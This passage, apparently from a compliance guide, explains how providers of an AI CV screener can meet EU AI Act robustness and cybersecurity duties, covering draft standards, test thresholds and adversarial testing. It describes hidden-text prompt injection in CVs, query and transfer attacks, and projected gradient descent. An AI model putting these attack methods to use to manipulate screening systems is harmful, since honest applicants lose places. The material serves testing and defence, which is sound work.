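**Circumstances (clause 6).** The draft uses "circumstances" for short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk, and "environment" for structural, long-term ones. A campaign that brings in 10,000 applications in a week would be a circumstance, while the recruiters' practice of reading only the top 50 is part of the environment. The clause also covers assets, meaning whatever needs protection. Annex D, on AI-specific assets, is "normative", so it is part of the requirements, whereas Annexes A and B only offer guidance.

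**Vulnerabilities and threats (clauses 7 and 8).** A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, and a threat is something that could exploit it. Each clause has a heading on how its subject links to the other and to the measures. These links make it easier for whoever checks the file to spot threats that no measure addresses and measures that address no threat.

**Risks (clause 9).** The draft leaves overall risk management to the provider's existing process and supplies AI-specific material for it. Its definition of cybersecurity risk combines the size of a loss or disruption with the probability of an incident, and a note to the definition describes the harm as being "to an organization". The draft also reproduces the Act's wider definition of risk, which covers any harm, and its introduction mentions harm to fundamental rights. A provider that scores risks by its own losses alone would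 underrate the manipulation of a CV screener, where the main victim is often the honest applicant who drops to 51st place and the employer may lose little.

Clause 10 of the draft covers measures against the five kinds of attack in Article 15(5). It divides the measures for each kind under the Act's five verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. This gives 25 headings. "Control" means limiting the consequences of an attack over time, and the draft allows organisational controls as well as technical ones. A further heading covers threats to generative models, including large language models. It is not subdivided in this way and fills less than two pages, although it may be the most relevant heading for a screener built on a language model.

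**Clause 11 of the draft covers testing.** Its headings on adversarial testing include choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge can determine the result, as in the earlier example of a score with 1,000 inputs. Other headings cover the events in a system's life that trigger testing, red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. The page numbers show that the acceptance criteria take up less than a page, so they are unlikely to include detailed pass marks for each kind of system.

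The documentation headings in clause 12 follow the earlier clauses, from circumstances to testing, and end with the instructions for use. A provider could already use this order for its own file at little risk, because Article 11 and Annex IV require the technical documentation to describe the system's testing and cybersecurity measures whatever the final standard contains.

The draft covers only AI-specific cybersecurity, not ordinary software security such as protecting the server that stores the CVs. Even after the standard is cited in the Official Journal, a provider would need other evidence for ordinary software security, for example through the Cyber Resilience Act.

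### When a technique is out of reach

The draft's introduction sets out four principles for interpreting it. According to Principle 3, security techniques for AI are not equally mature or available for every system. Where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures, provided it can justify them in the technical documentation.

Suppose a provider builds its screener on another company's language model and can only send text to it and receive answers, so the provider cannot retrain the model on manipulated CVs to make it more resistant. Under Principle 3, the provider could instead compare the extracted text with the visible page, and record why it could not retrain the model, which attacks the comparison catches, and how often those attacks still succeed. Recording only that retraining was impossible would not justify the choice of replacement.

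The principle does not settle whether a technique is unattainable because it costs too much. A small provider will want to argue that it is. An applicant harmed by an attack could respond that the Act ties the measures to the risk, and that the risk to applicants is the same whatever the provider's size. Until the final text or an authority settles this, a provider can more safely rely on a technical obstacle than on cost to show that a technique is unattainable.

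Principle 3 appears in the introduction, which by convention contains no requirements. Those are in the standard's numbered clauses, so a provider that plans to rely on Principle 3 should check that the clauses of the final standard allow the same flexibility.

### What the draft counts as an adversarial example

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition is narrower than the Act's wording, which refers to inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake and sets no limit on the size of the change.

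The definition fits a photograph with faint added noise, but it is harder to apply to a CV with 200 hidden words, because the text changes a lot while the page looks the same. "Significantly different" is also hard to apply. When an applicant moves from 51st to 50th place, their score barely changes, but a recruiter now reads their CV.

Two other terms in the draft help to fill the gap. Indirect prompt injection means embedding instructions in data that the system later processes, such as a document or web page. Model evasion is an attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs or classes of inputs, with no condition about size. Applied to the cases in this field, the definitions give these results:

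| Input | Adversarial example | Indirect prompt injection | Model evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with faint noise that changes the classification | Yes | No | Yes |
| CV with a hidden command that raises its rank | Depends on how one measures the change | Yes | Yes |
| CV with a hidden list of invented skills that raises its rank | Depends on how one measures the change | No | Yes |

The last row matters most in practice because Zhang and colleagues found no instruction in more than 90% of the hidden passages they detected. A provider that tested only for small perturbations and hidden commands could miss most of the manipulation in real CVs. The heading in clause 10 covers "adversarial attacks or model evasion", and the draft's scope also uses both terms, so test plans should address both.

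The definitions of data poisoning and indirect prompt injection also overlap. The Act describes data poisoning as tampering with training data, but the draft extends the term to data that a system retrieves while in use. If a recruiter's AI agent keeps a database of candidates' web pages, a hostile instruction on one of those pages could count as both. The provider can test it once and list it under both headings.

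The draft also does not settle whether an applicant who manipulates a screening system counts as an attacker. Its introduction refers to "unauthorized" third parties, following Article 15, while its definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious" ones, following recital 76. Someone who exaggerates their skills in white text to get an interview is easier to describe as unauthorised than as malicious.

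### What happened to the robustness standard

JTC 21 first planned one standard for several parts of the Act. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, describes an "AI Trustworthiness Framework" that would answer five of the Commission's ten requests: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The committee declined to write it jointly with the international organisations ISO and IEC because of the particular European context, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

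By May 2025, JTC 21 had divided the framework into parts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* listed Part 2, prEN 18229-2, as "Accuracy and robustness". But in July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed Part 2 as transparency, between Part 1 on logging and Part 3 on human oversight. It listed no part on accuracy or robustness.

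Accuracy and robustness returned as separate projects on 4 August 2026. DIN lists Part 4 on accuracy. Its entry for Part 5 on robustness gives a planned number, EN 18229-5, and the responsible working group, but no draft, and none appears to have followed by early December.

DIN still lists the 2026 draft of Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with an edition date of January 2027, but the abstract describes a document on transparency. A provider that orders it for help with distribution shift will probably get the wrong standard.

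EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long Part 5 could take. JTC 21 had adopted its proposal by September 2024, and the Official Journal cited the standard 25 months later. At the same pace from August 2026, a robustness standard would gain legal effect in September 2028. By then the high-risk rules will apply to both Annex III systems and Annex I products. Part 5 may move faster, because JTC 21 had already worked on robustness under the old plan and may be able to skip the Formal Vote. To be ready for hiring systems in December 2027, it would have to go from registration to citation in 16 months.

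The Commission's request gave robustness and cybersecurity equal standing, but in 2026 JTC 21 produced a public draft only for cybersecurity. The provider of a CV screener can therefore buy a detailed European draft on hidden text but has no equivalent for changes in the applicant pool. The cybersecurity draft does not cover ordinary changes in the labour market because it deals with attacks by third parties. Article 15(1) requires consistent performance whether or not a standard exists, so the law gives providers no reason to put most of their effort into attacks, though the available draft may tempt them to.

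### International standards on robustness

In the meantime, providers can get some help from the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys existing methods, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a technical report in December 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has a certain property. Part 3, on statistical methods, is the most relevant to distribution shift, but its February 2026 edition was still a draft (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2026).

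An earlier draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser built for German as people speak it in Germany, background noise tests robustness inside the domain, and Austrian German tests it outside. The draft also counts a changed mix of familiar inputs, such as a higher share of male speakers, as a shift outside the domain. If the system understands 88% of men's sentences and 96% of women's, it would understand 92% overall with equal numbers of men and women, but 89.6% if 80% of the speakers were men.

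A provider's duty can still apply to cases that are "outside the domain" in this sense. If a CV screener is advertised across Europe, for example, a new mix of European applicants is still within its intended purpose, even where Part 3 would class the change as out of distribution.

The draft also includes a procedure that providers can follow now. It requires the developer to specify the expected disturbances when planning the system, and to set and justify thresholds no later than the design stage. Testers then measure the effect of each disturbance, separately where possible and in meaningful combinations. If the system does not keep learning, the same thresholds apply to new data collected regularly during use. However, the procedure covers only neural networks, and following it gives no presumption of conformity.

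### The standing of each document

The table includes two standards from outside this sequence. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, went to enquiry in the same month as the cybersecurity draft. ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, has published EN 304 223 on baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. The prefix "EN" means that a document is a European standard, but not that the Official Journal has cited it under the AI Act.

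| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Coverage | Legal effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Adopted July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 | Quality management | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers, which do not include the system's performance under Article 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, enquiry from May 2026 | AI-specific cybersecurity, including adversarial inputs | None |
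| prEN 18228 | Draft, enquiry from May 2026 | Risk management | None |
| prEN 18229-5 | Registered August 2026, no public draft | Robustness | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Parts 1 and 2 published, Part 3 in draft in February 2026 | Robustness of neural networks | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Baseline cybersecurity for AI models and systems | None |

"None" in the last column means that following the document does not create a presumption of conformity. It can still serve as evidence, because a published standard is one indication of the state of the art that Article 8 refers to. A draft is weaker evidence, but a provider that ignores a threat named in a widely circulated draft should expect an authority to ask why. A provider that uses a draft should record the version number and date, and later keep a list of the differences between that version and the final text.

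### Official guidance and its limits

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published practical guides in December 2025. Guide 10 covers robustness and Guide 11 covers cybersecurity, so together they address both threats discussed here. Neither guide is binding, following them gives no presumption of conformity, and authorities in other member states can take a different view. The guides are useful because they show what one supervisor considers good practice, which matters most to providers that sell in Spain. They predate the July 2026 amendment, so providers should check their dates and legal references against the amended Act.

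Guidance from the Commission would carry more weight across the EU, though it would not bind the courts either. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. These guidelines could explain phrases such as "as resilient as possible". *EU AI Act* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, summarises draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Those drafts help a provider determine whether Article 15 applies to its product, but they do not explain how to comply.

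Article 41 also allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to adopt common specifications when harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC are late or inadequate. These are technical requirements written into EU law, and a system that follows them gains a presumption of conformity. Robustness would be an obvious subject because its standard is so far behind. Common specifications would leave providers less freedom than a harmonised standard does, because a provider that chose another method would have to justify that its solution was at least equivalent.

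## Deciding what to test and how much failure is acceptable

Neither Article 15 of the AI Act nor any published standard limits how often a CV screener may fail, so the provider has to write its own test plan and choose its own limits. Article 9, on risk management, governs how it does both.

### What Article 9 requires of a test

Article 9, as published on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the system can pose when used as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Paragraph 3 limits both duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical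 information.

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* gives the example of a busy doctor who relies too heavily on a diagnostic system's suggestions. A recruiter who invites the ten highest-ranked candidates without reading their CVs would be similar. It is less clear whether an applicant who hides text is misusing the screener, because the employer is the one using it. The provider does not need to settle this, because the manipulation happens while the employer uses the system as intended and is common enough to be a known risk of that use.

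Paragraph 8 requires testing before the system goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is what the provider measures, such as the share of suitable candidates who reach the top 50. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but the term most naturally means a limit on how often something may go wrong. To be testable, the limit also needs a defined set of cases and a confidence level. "The screener resists hidden text" is too vague to test. A provider could instead require that hidden text lift fewer than 1% of weak CVs into the top 50, with 95% confidence.

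### Writing the operating domain

The operating domain is the documented range of inputs, users, places and conditions for which the provider says the system works. The AI Act does not require a document with that name, but the EU's rules on automated driving use the same idea. As first adopted in 2022, those European Union rules describe a vehicle's domain in terms of physical surroundings, environmental conditions, moving objects such as cyclists, and limits on operation. A CV screener needs different fields:

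| Field | Possible entry | Sign that a case is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Ranks applicants for one vacancy. Recruiters read the top 50 and choose. | The employer rejects people automatically by score. |
| Jobs | 40 listed office and technical occupations | The occupation code is not on the list. |
| People | Adults applying from any EU country | The address is outside the EU, or the applicant is under 18. |
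| Inputs | PDF or Word files of up to 8 pages, in English, German or Portuguese | The software detects another format, length or language. |
| Conditions | Up to 10,000 applications per vacancy, with a named version of the text extractor | The logs show a higher number or another version. |

The provider should also write down what happens to a case outside the domain. Here, the system could withhold a score and send the CV to a recruiter.

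The right-hand column shows whether an entry is precise enough. If the provider had written "typical European CVs", testers could not tell which CVs fell outside the description or what to sample. The "People" field also matters legally, because Article 9(9) requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. If the provider's customers advertise apprenticeships, 17-year-olds could still apply even if the document says "adults".

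### Writing the threat model

A threat model states who may attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Guide 5, the risk management guide from AESIA (2025), offers a way to find the attackers. The provider lists the system's components, then the threats to each one, then the weaknesses through which a threat could cause harm. In the guide's example, a system recommends employees for promotion, and an outsider contaminates its training data. A tester needs more detail than that:

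| Field | Possible entry for a CV screener |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An applicant, or a CV-writing service with many clients |
| Goal | Move a CV from outside the top 50 into it |
| Knowledge | The job advertisement and published research on language models, but not this model's weights |
| Access | One upload per vacancy, plus unlimited trials on an employer account that the service has bought |
| Permitted changes | Any text or formatting in the applicant's own file, while the real qualifications stay the same |
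| Success | The CV enters the top 50 and would not have done so unaltered |
| Excluded | Break-ins to the server, which the provider covers under ordinary software security |

Providers are most likely to understate an attacker's knowledge and access. A single applicant gets one attempt and never learns the score, so a threat model based on that applicant makes the system look safer than it is. But a CV-writing service can buy the product, test thousands of versions of a CV and sell the one that works. A provider that sells accounts to anyone who pays should assume that an attacker has one.

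### Robustness of what, and to what

The domain and the threat model describe the conditions the system must cope with, but not which part of its performance has to hold up. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates these questions as "robustness to what" and "robustness of what", and argues that a system is robust only relative to an answer to both.

The right metric depends on which errors do most harm. A video filter for children should let through very little harmful content, even if it also blocks some acceptable videos. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may tolerate false alarms. The provider of a CV screener could track what share of suitable candidates it finds when the applicant pool changes, and how many top-50 places attackers gain by manipulation. It has to measure both under ordinary conditions first to get a baseline.

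Tamponi and colleagues name three things that determine which disturbances to test:

- **Use case.** This covers the field, the task and the surroundings. A hospital scanner may need to cope with different radiation doses, and a CV screener with new file templates.
- **Data.** Testers can add blur or simulated weather to images. With text, they change characters, words or whole sentences.
- **Model.** Different designs have different weak points. For instance, batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

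The paper illustrates this with two studies of medical image classifiers that use similar neural networks. One group tested a kidney cancer classifier with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. Another group trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Both groups compared results before and after the change in inputs using AUROC, which summarises how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases.

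Researchers tested similar systems in very different ways, but the comparison does not show that the systems needed different tests. A kidney cancer classifier will also receive slides from unfamiliar laboratories, and someone could also tamper with a chest X-ray. Under Article 15, a provider of either product would have to consider both threats, and could omit one only for a reason based on how people will use the product.

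### The dispute over general standards

Tamponi and colleagues use the framework to criticise the planned European standards, which are "horizontal", meaning that they apply to every kind of AI system. They argue that a horizontal robustness standard will be too generic to guide providers in choosing disturbances, tests and thresholds, and that it will lead to arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. They add that the Commission itself, in its request to the standards bodies, expects at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them.

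According to the paper, the Commission's Joint Research Centre takes the opposite view. It wants a small number of horizontal requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary, and expects the general requirements to be clear enough to apply in practice. Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible, although they accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. Time also favours general standards, since even the general robustness standard is unfinished and a separate one for each field would probably take longer.

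The proposed compromise is a general standard for principles and vocabulary, linked to standards for each domain and a regularly updated collection of recommended practices. Providers could add their own methods to the collection, but only as informative material. The proposal would help most with the list of disturbances, because providers of different screeners face much the same file formats and tricks. It would help less with thresholds, which depend on how much harm people are willing to accept.

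### AESIA's six steps

Guide 10, the robustness guide from AESIA (2025), arranges the work as a cycle:

1. Set the robustness objectives and the metrics for them.
2. Plan experiments, using statistical, formal or empirical methods or a mixture.
3. Run them, and record the results and datasets.
4. Analyse the results against the metrics from step 1.
5. Interpret them together, including how they change over time.
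6. Decide whether the system is robust enough. If not, return to the step that can fix the problem and repeat.

In the guide's employee-promotion example, the provider sets thresholds during design and prepares validation data that it does not use in training. It finds no suitable formal method, so it combines statistical and empirical ones. It stores each round of experiments in version control with the model version it tested, so an assessor can later see what the provider knew at each point.

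Step 6 needs more discipline than the guide asks for. After a failure, the provider may add objectives or metrics, rethink the experiments, change how it collects data or correct the analysis, then repeat the cycle until it reaches the goal. Some of these changes are legitimate, since an experiment can be badly designed. But a provider that keeps changing the test will eventually pass by luck, and that risk is easy to calculate.

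### How many trials a threshold needs

Suppose the true failure rate is p and testers draw n cases independently from those the system will meet. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above the bound would complete the test without a failure at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the tested system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

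Every failure raises the number of trials needed:

| Failures observed | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

The provider has to choose a row before testing. If it plans 300 trials, sees one failure and then adds 170 more, it has given itself two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

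A good system can also fail a small test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A larger test reduces this risk. If the provider tests 3,000 cases and allows up to 20 failures, a pass still shows a failure rate below 1%, and the same system passes about 92% of the time.

The trials must also be independent. Ten versions of each of 30 CVs make 300 files, but if all versions of a CV tend to fail together, the test provides little more information than 30 trials, and the bound rises to almost 10%. The bound for a subgroup likewise depends on the number of trials in that subgroup. If 30 of 300 sampled applicants want to work remotely and the system fails on none of them, its failure rate for such applicants could still be almost 10%.

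The same formula gives the chance of passing AESIA's step 6 by luck. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 300 test cases without a failure. If the provider draws a fresh sample after each failed test, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 40%. To allow five attempts and keep the overall risk of a lucky pass at 5%, each test needs 99% confidence, which takes 459 trials without failure. Reusing the same 300 cases is worse, because the provider may have fixed the system only for those cases.

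### Why the calculation does not cover an attacker

The formula applies only when cases in use arise in roughly the same way as those in the sample. Suppose that one in 10,000 random wordings of a hidden passage lifts a weak CV into the top 50. A tester who tries 300 random wordings has a 97% chance of finding none that work, and the resulting 1% bound holds only for random wordings. A CV-writing service that tries 30,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, which it can then sell to every client.

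One of Guide 10's examples has this limitation. The provider of a system that classifies reports as true or false worries that certain keywords could change the result, so it randomly changes 5% of the words in each report and checks how much the output changes. This is a reasonable test of how the system handles ordinary differences in wording, but a poor test of how it handles someone who is looking for the keywords.

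A provider can still use the formula against attacks if it counts each trial as a complete attack on one randomly chosen CV, with a stated method and number of attempts. If 300 such attacks all fail, the provider can be 95% confident that this method, with this many attempts, succeeds on fewer than about 1% of CVs. This bound doesn't apply to better attacks, so the threshold has to specify the method and the number of attempts.

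### Who decides what is acceptable

Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, to be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgment. Teichmann notes that the Act gives no numerical thresholds for harms such as discrimination. On that reading, developers make the design choices, while standards bodies and regulators work out metrics and acceptable levels over time. Until they do, the provider has to decide what risk is acceptable, and an authority may later disagree.

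Some other EU rules do give numerical limits. The 2022 automated-driving rules suggest an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on existing accident data, and let manufacturers justify another metric. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* sets specifications for fingerprints and facial images in the Entry/Exit System, which registers non-EU travellers at the external borders. According to Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for entry exit system*, the limit for wrongly matching a traveller to a record is 0.1%, and the limit for missing a match is 1.5% with fingerprints alone and 1% with fingerprints and a face.

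Those cases are easier than hiring because people agree on what counts as a death or a wrong match. Even then, it may be impossible to test directly whether a system meets a numerical limit. Showing fewer than one death per 10 million hours at 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than 3,400 years of nonstop driving by one vehicle. The driving rules therefore combine traffic scenarios, tests, audits and reporting from vehicles in service.

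AESIA's Guide 5 has the provider set its "risk appetite" before it assesses any risk. The provider scores probability from 1 to 3 and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and compares the product with a limit, which is 4 out of 15 in the guide's example. The score is not a failure rate, so the provider has to define the probability levels to connect the two. With a limit of 4, a risk with an impact of 4 is acceptable only at probability level 1, "unlikely". If "unlikely" means fewer than one case in 1,000, the test needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A risk with an impact of 5 is never acceptable under this limit, because its lowest possible score is 5.

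A more direct method is to derive the threshold from the amount of harm the provider will accept. Suppose a vacancy attracts 10,000 applications, 1% of them contain hidden text, and the provider decides that manipulation may take at most one of the top 50 places on average. Then at most one of the 100 manipulated CVs may succeed, so the threshold is 1%, and showing that the system meets it takes about 300 attack trials with no successes. If the share of manipulated CVs doubles, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the number of trials rises to about 600. The provider can defend every step except the decision to allow one lost place, which is a value judgement made on behalf of applicants who had no say in it.

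In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) objected to leaving such judgements to companies and standards bodies. They argued that regulators and affected people should take part in them, because no technical method can settle how much risk to a fundamental right is acceptable. To act on this, the provider of a screener could ask employee representatives and job seekers about the limit before setting it, and record their objections.

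Whether providers may take cost into account is also disputed. Article 9(5) requires them to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design, and does not mention cost. Teichmann nevertheless reads into the Act a safety-engineering principle that a provider must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. In 2010 the Commission rejected a cost-based reading of similar wording for medical devices, according to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who thought such strictness unworkable and likely to make companies fudge their risk limits. Until a court decides, a provider that rejects a feasible measure mainly because of its price takes a legal risk.

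### Trading ordinary accuracy for robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within a stated limit. Making a model more robust can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. For example, a list of skills is useful evidence about most honest job applicants, so a model that relies on it ranks them more accurately. But a dishonest applicant can then raise their ranking by adding false skills. Training the model to give these lists less weight makes it harder to manipulate but loses some of the useful evidence.

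Take two invented models and 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 manipulate their CVs as effectively as the tested attack:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Errors on 9,900 honest CVs | Errors on 100 manipulated CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 40% | 594 | 60 |
| Model B | 90% | 75% | 990 | 25 |

The provider should compare the models by how many suitable, honest candidates reach the top 50, rather than by total errors, because recruiters read only 50 CVs. Model A makes 361 fewer errors in total and would still make fewer until about 10% of applicants manipulated their CVs. But if A's 60 errors all put manipulated CVs at the top, those CVs would fill the entire list. The provider should also check whether a safeguard outside the model would avoid the trade-off.

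Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how the Act's requirements interact and to seek an appropriate balance, so it cannot report the robustness figure and leave out the loss on other metrics. Research papers often do not examine that loss. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 74 papers that measured an additional property such as robustness or fairness. Researchers tried to improve that property in 62 of them, but examined the effect on other metrics in only 48. A provider that adopts a published method may have to measure the side effects itself.

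### How a plan goes wrong

Roth and colleagues use the term "specification overfitting" for when a system improves on a stated metric at the expense of the real requirement or the main task. For example, a provider might train its CV screener to ignore any passage that resembles the hidden skill lists in its test. The screener would pass the test but might also ignore the skills sections of honest CVs. To catch this, the plan needs a second threshold for performance on honest CVs, and test cases that the developers have not seen.

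**Choosing the threshold after the results** defeats the purpose of Article 9(8). If a screener fails on 2.7% of cases and the provider then sets the limit at 3%, the screener is certain to pass. A dated plan, stored before the final test, shows whether the limit was set in advance. If the provider later finds that a threshold was badly chosen, for example because it measured total errors, it should record the old limit, the result and the reason for the change, and test the new limit on new data.

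Drawing the operating domain around known failures is harder to detect, because the resulting document looks careful. Suppose the limit is 2.5% and a test of 1,000 CVs gives these results:

| CVs | Number | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a career gap | 150 | 18 | 12% |
| Without a career gap | 850 | 17 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% |

The provider adds "continuous employment history" to the domain, and the measured failure rate drops from 3.5% to 2%. Nothing changes for employers, who will still receive CVs from people who took time off to raise children or recover from illness. The exclusion also hides a risk to fundamental rights, because those people may be the ones the screener treats unfairly.

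A provider can honestly exclude some kinds of CV. If the screener cannot process handwritten CVs, for example, the provider can exclude them, have the software recognise them and send them to a recruiter. The provider could treat CVs with career gaps the same way, but recruiters would then have to read 15% of all applications themselves, and the provider would have to tell customers this before they buy.

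## Testing against adversarial inputs

A test attack searches for a permitted change to the input that makes the system fail. One success proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed search may mean either that the system is robust or that the search was too weak. Researchers have often concluded that a system was robust when their search was too weak, so a provider has to check the attack as carefully as the system itself.

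### Projected gradient descent

The standard search for images is projected gradient descent. The tester needs the model's weights and a loss, which is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows, for each number in the input, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set the method out as an algorithm. With a limit e on the change to any one number, it runs like this:

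1. Start at a random point within e of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each number by a fixed step, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project back into the allowed set. Any number that is now more than e from its original value returns to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often hundreds of times.
6. Restart from a new random point, and keep any input that the model gets wrong.

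In symbols, with step size a, loss L and correct answer y, steps 2 to 4 are:

x_next = Proj(x + a × sign(∇L(x, y)))

Take two pixels with values 0.50 and 0.20, a limit of 0.03 and a step of 0.02:

| | Gradient signs | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | | | 0.51, 0.19 |
| Step 1 | +, − | 0.53, 0.17 | 0.53, 0.17 |
| Step 2 | +, − | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.53, 0.17 |
| Step 3 | −, − | 0.51, 0.15 | 0.51, 0.17 |

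At step 3 the gradient for the first pixel has changed sign. That cannot happen in the earlier linear score with 1,000 inputs, where the gradient is constant and one step is enough. In a deep network the best direction changes as the input changes, so the tester has to keep recalculating it. The search can also get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a more damaging input exists elsewhere, and restarting from other points reduces that risk.

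The loss that a tester maximises must measure the failure that matters. Tramèr and colleagues found that many researchers had maximised a loss that was a poor guide to whether the attack succeeded. Suppose a recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs, and a tester of the CV screener maximises the number of places a CV gains. A passage that lifts a CV from 900th to 400th place then scores higher than one that lifts a CV from 51st to 50th, though only the second changes which CVs the recruiter reads.

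Testing with stronger attacks gives a lower robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a network trained to resist attack and tested on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. The network classified 710 correctly when they were unaltered, 465 after 100 steps of projected gradient descent with a limit of 4/255, and 422 after AutoAttack, a stronger package of attacks. Testing with projected gradient descent alone would have overstated the number classified correctly under attack by 43.

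### Attackers without the weights

Most attackers do not have the model's weights. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers with full access, attackers who can submit inputs and see the scores, and attackers who see only the final output. Attacks can also come from a second model or through a physical object. Each kind of test assumes something different:

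| Test | What the attacker has | Who this could be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights and code | An insider, or anyone if the provider built its screener on a model with public weights |
| Queries with scores | Submissions, and a score for each | A CV-writing service with an employer account |
| Queries with decisions only | Submissions, and the final result | An applicant who learns only whether they got an interview |
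| Transfer | A similar model | Someone with a public language model and the job advertisement |
| Physical | Control of an object in front of the camera, plus any of the above | A traveller at a face-recognition gate |

In a query attack, the tester repeatedly changes the input, submits it, and keeps each change that moves the score in the desired direction. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tests a defended malware detector. One query attack succeeded in 24.3% of cases, with an average of 2,847 queries, while gradient attacks succeeded in 31.2 to 37.2%. If a provider allowed each account 100 queries a day, 2,847 queries would take about a month with one account but about three days with ten.

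In a transfer attack, the tester attacks a similar model and submits the resulting inputs to the real one. The cybersecurity guide from AESIA (2025) warns that attackers can prepare this by querying a system until they can train a copy. Sometimes they do not need a copy, because they can attack a published network that the system was built from. For one model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, robust accuracy fell from 71.28% in the standard test to 64.20% when testers added attacks made on the published network underlying the model.

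Physical tests are harder because the attacker controls an object rather than the pixels. Distance, angle and light change how a printed pattern looks to the camera. Testers therefore average the gradient over many simulated views, a technique called expectation over transformation, then print the pattern and test it in front of the real camera. They should report success per visit as well as per photograph. If a pattern works in 20% of photographs, and the gate takes three independent photographs, the traveller has a 49% chance of at least one success.

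A provider should run gradient tests where it can, even if it keeps the weights secret, because these tests search for adversarial inputs more efficiently and attackers may obtain a copy of the weights. Nasr and colleagues also argue against artificially limiting the tester's computing power, because they consider a defence insecure if it can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors. A provider that builds a screener on someone else's hosted model may only be able to query that model, and then has to say so when it reports the result.

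### Limits for images, records and text

For images, the usual limits are 8/255 or 4/255 in the max norm, so each colour value may change by at most 8 or 4 of its 255 steps. Researchers also use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 colour values, an attacker under an L2 limit of 0.5 can change every value by about 2.3/255 (0.5/√3072) or a single value by half its range. The two limits permit different attacks, so results under one cannot be compared with results under the other.

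Such limits make little sense for a table of facts about a person. If a credit model scales ages from 18 to 98 onto a range from 0 to 1, a max-norm limit of 0.03 lets the attacker become 2.4 years older, which is impossible, but does not let them choose a different purpose for the loan, which is free. The tester should set a rule for each field instead:

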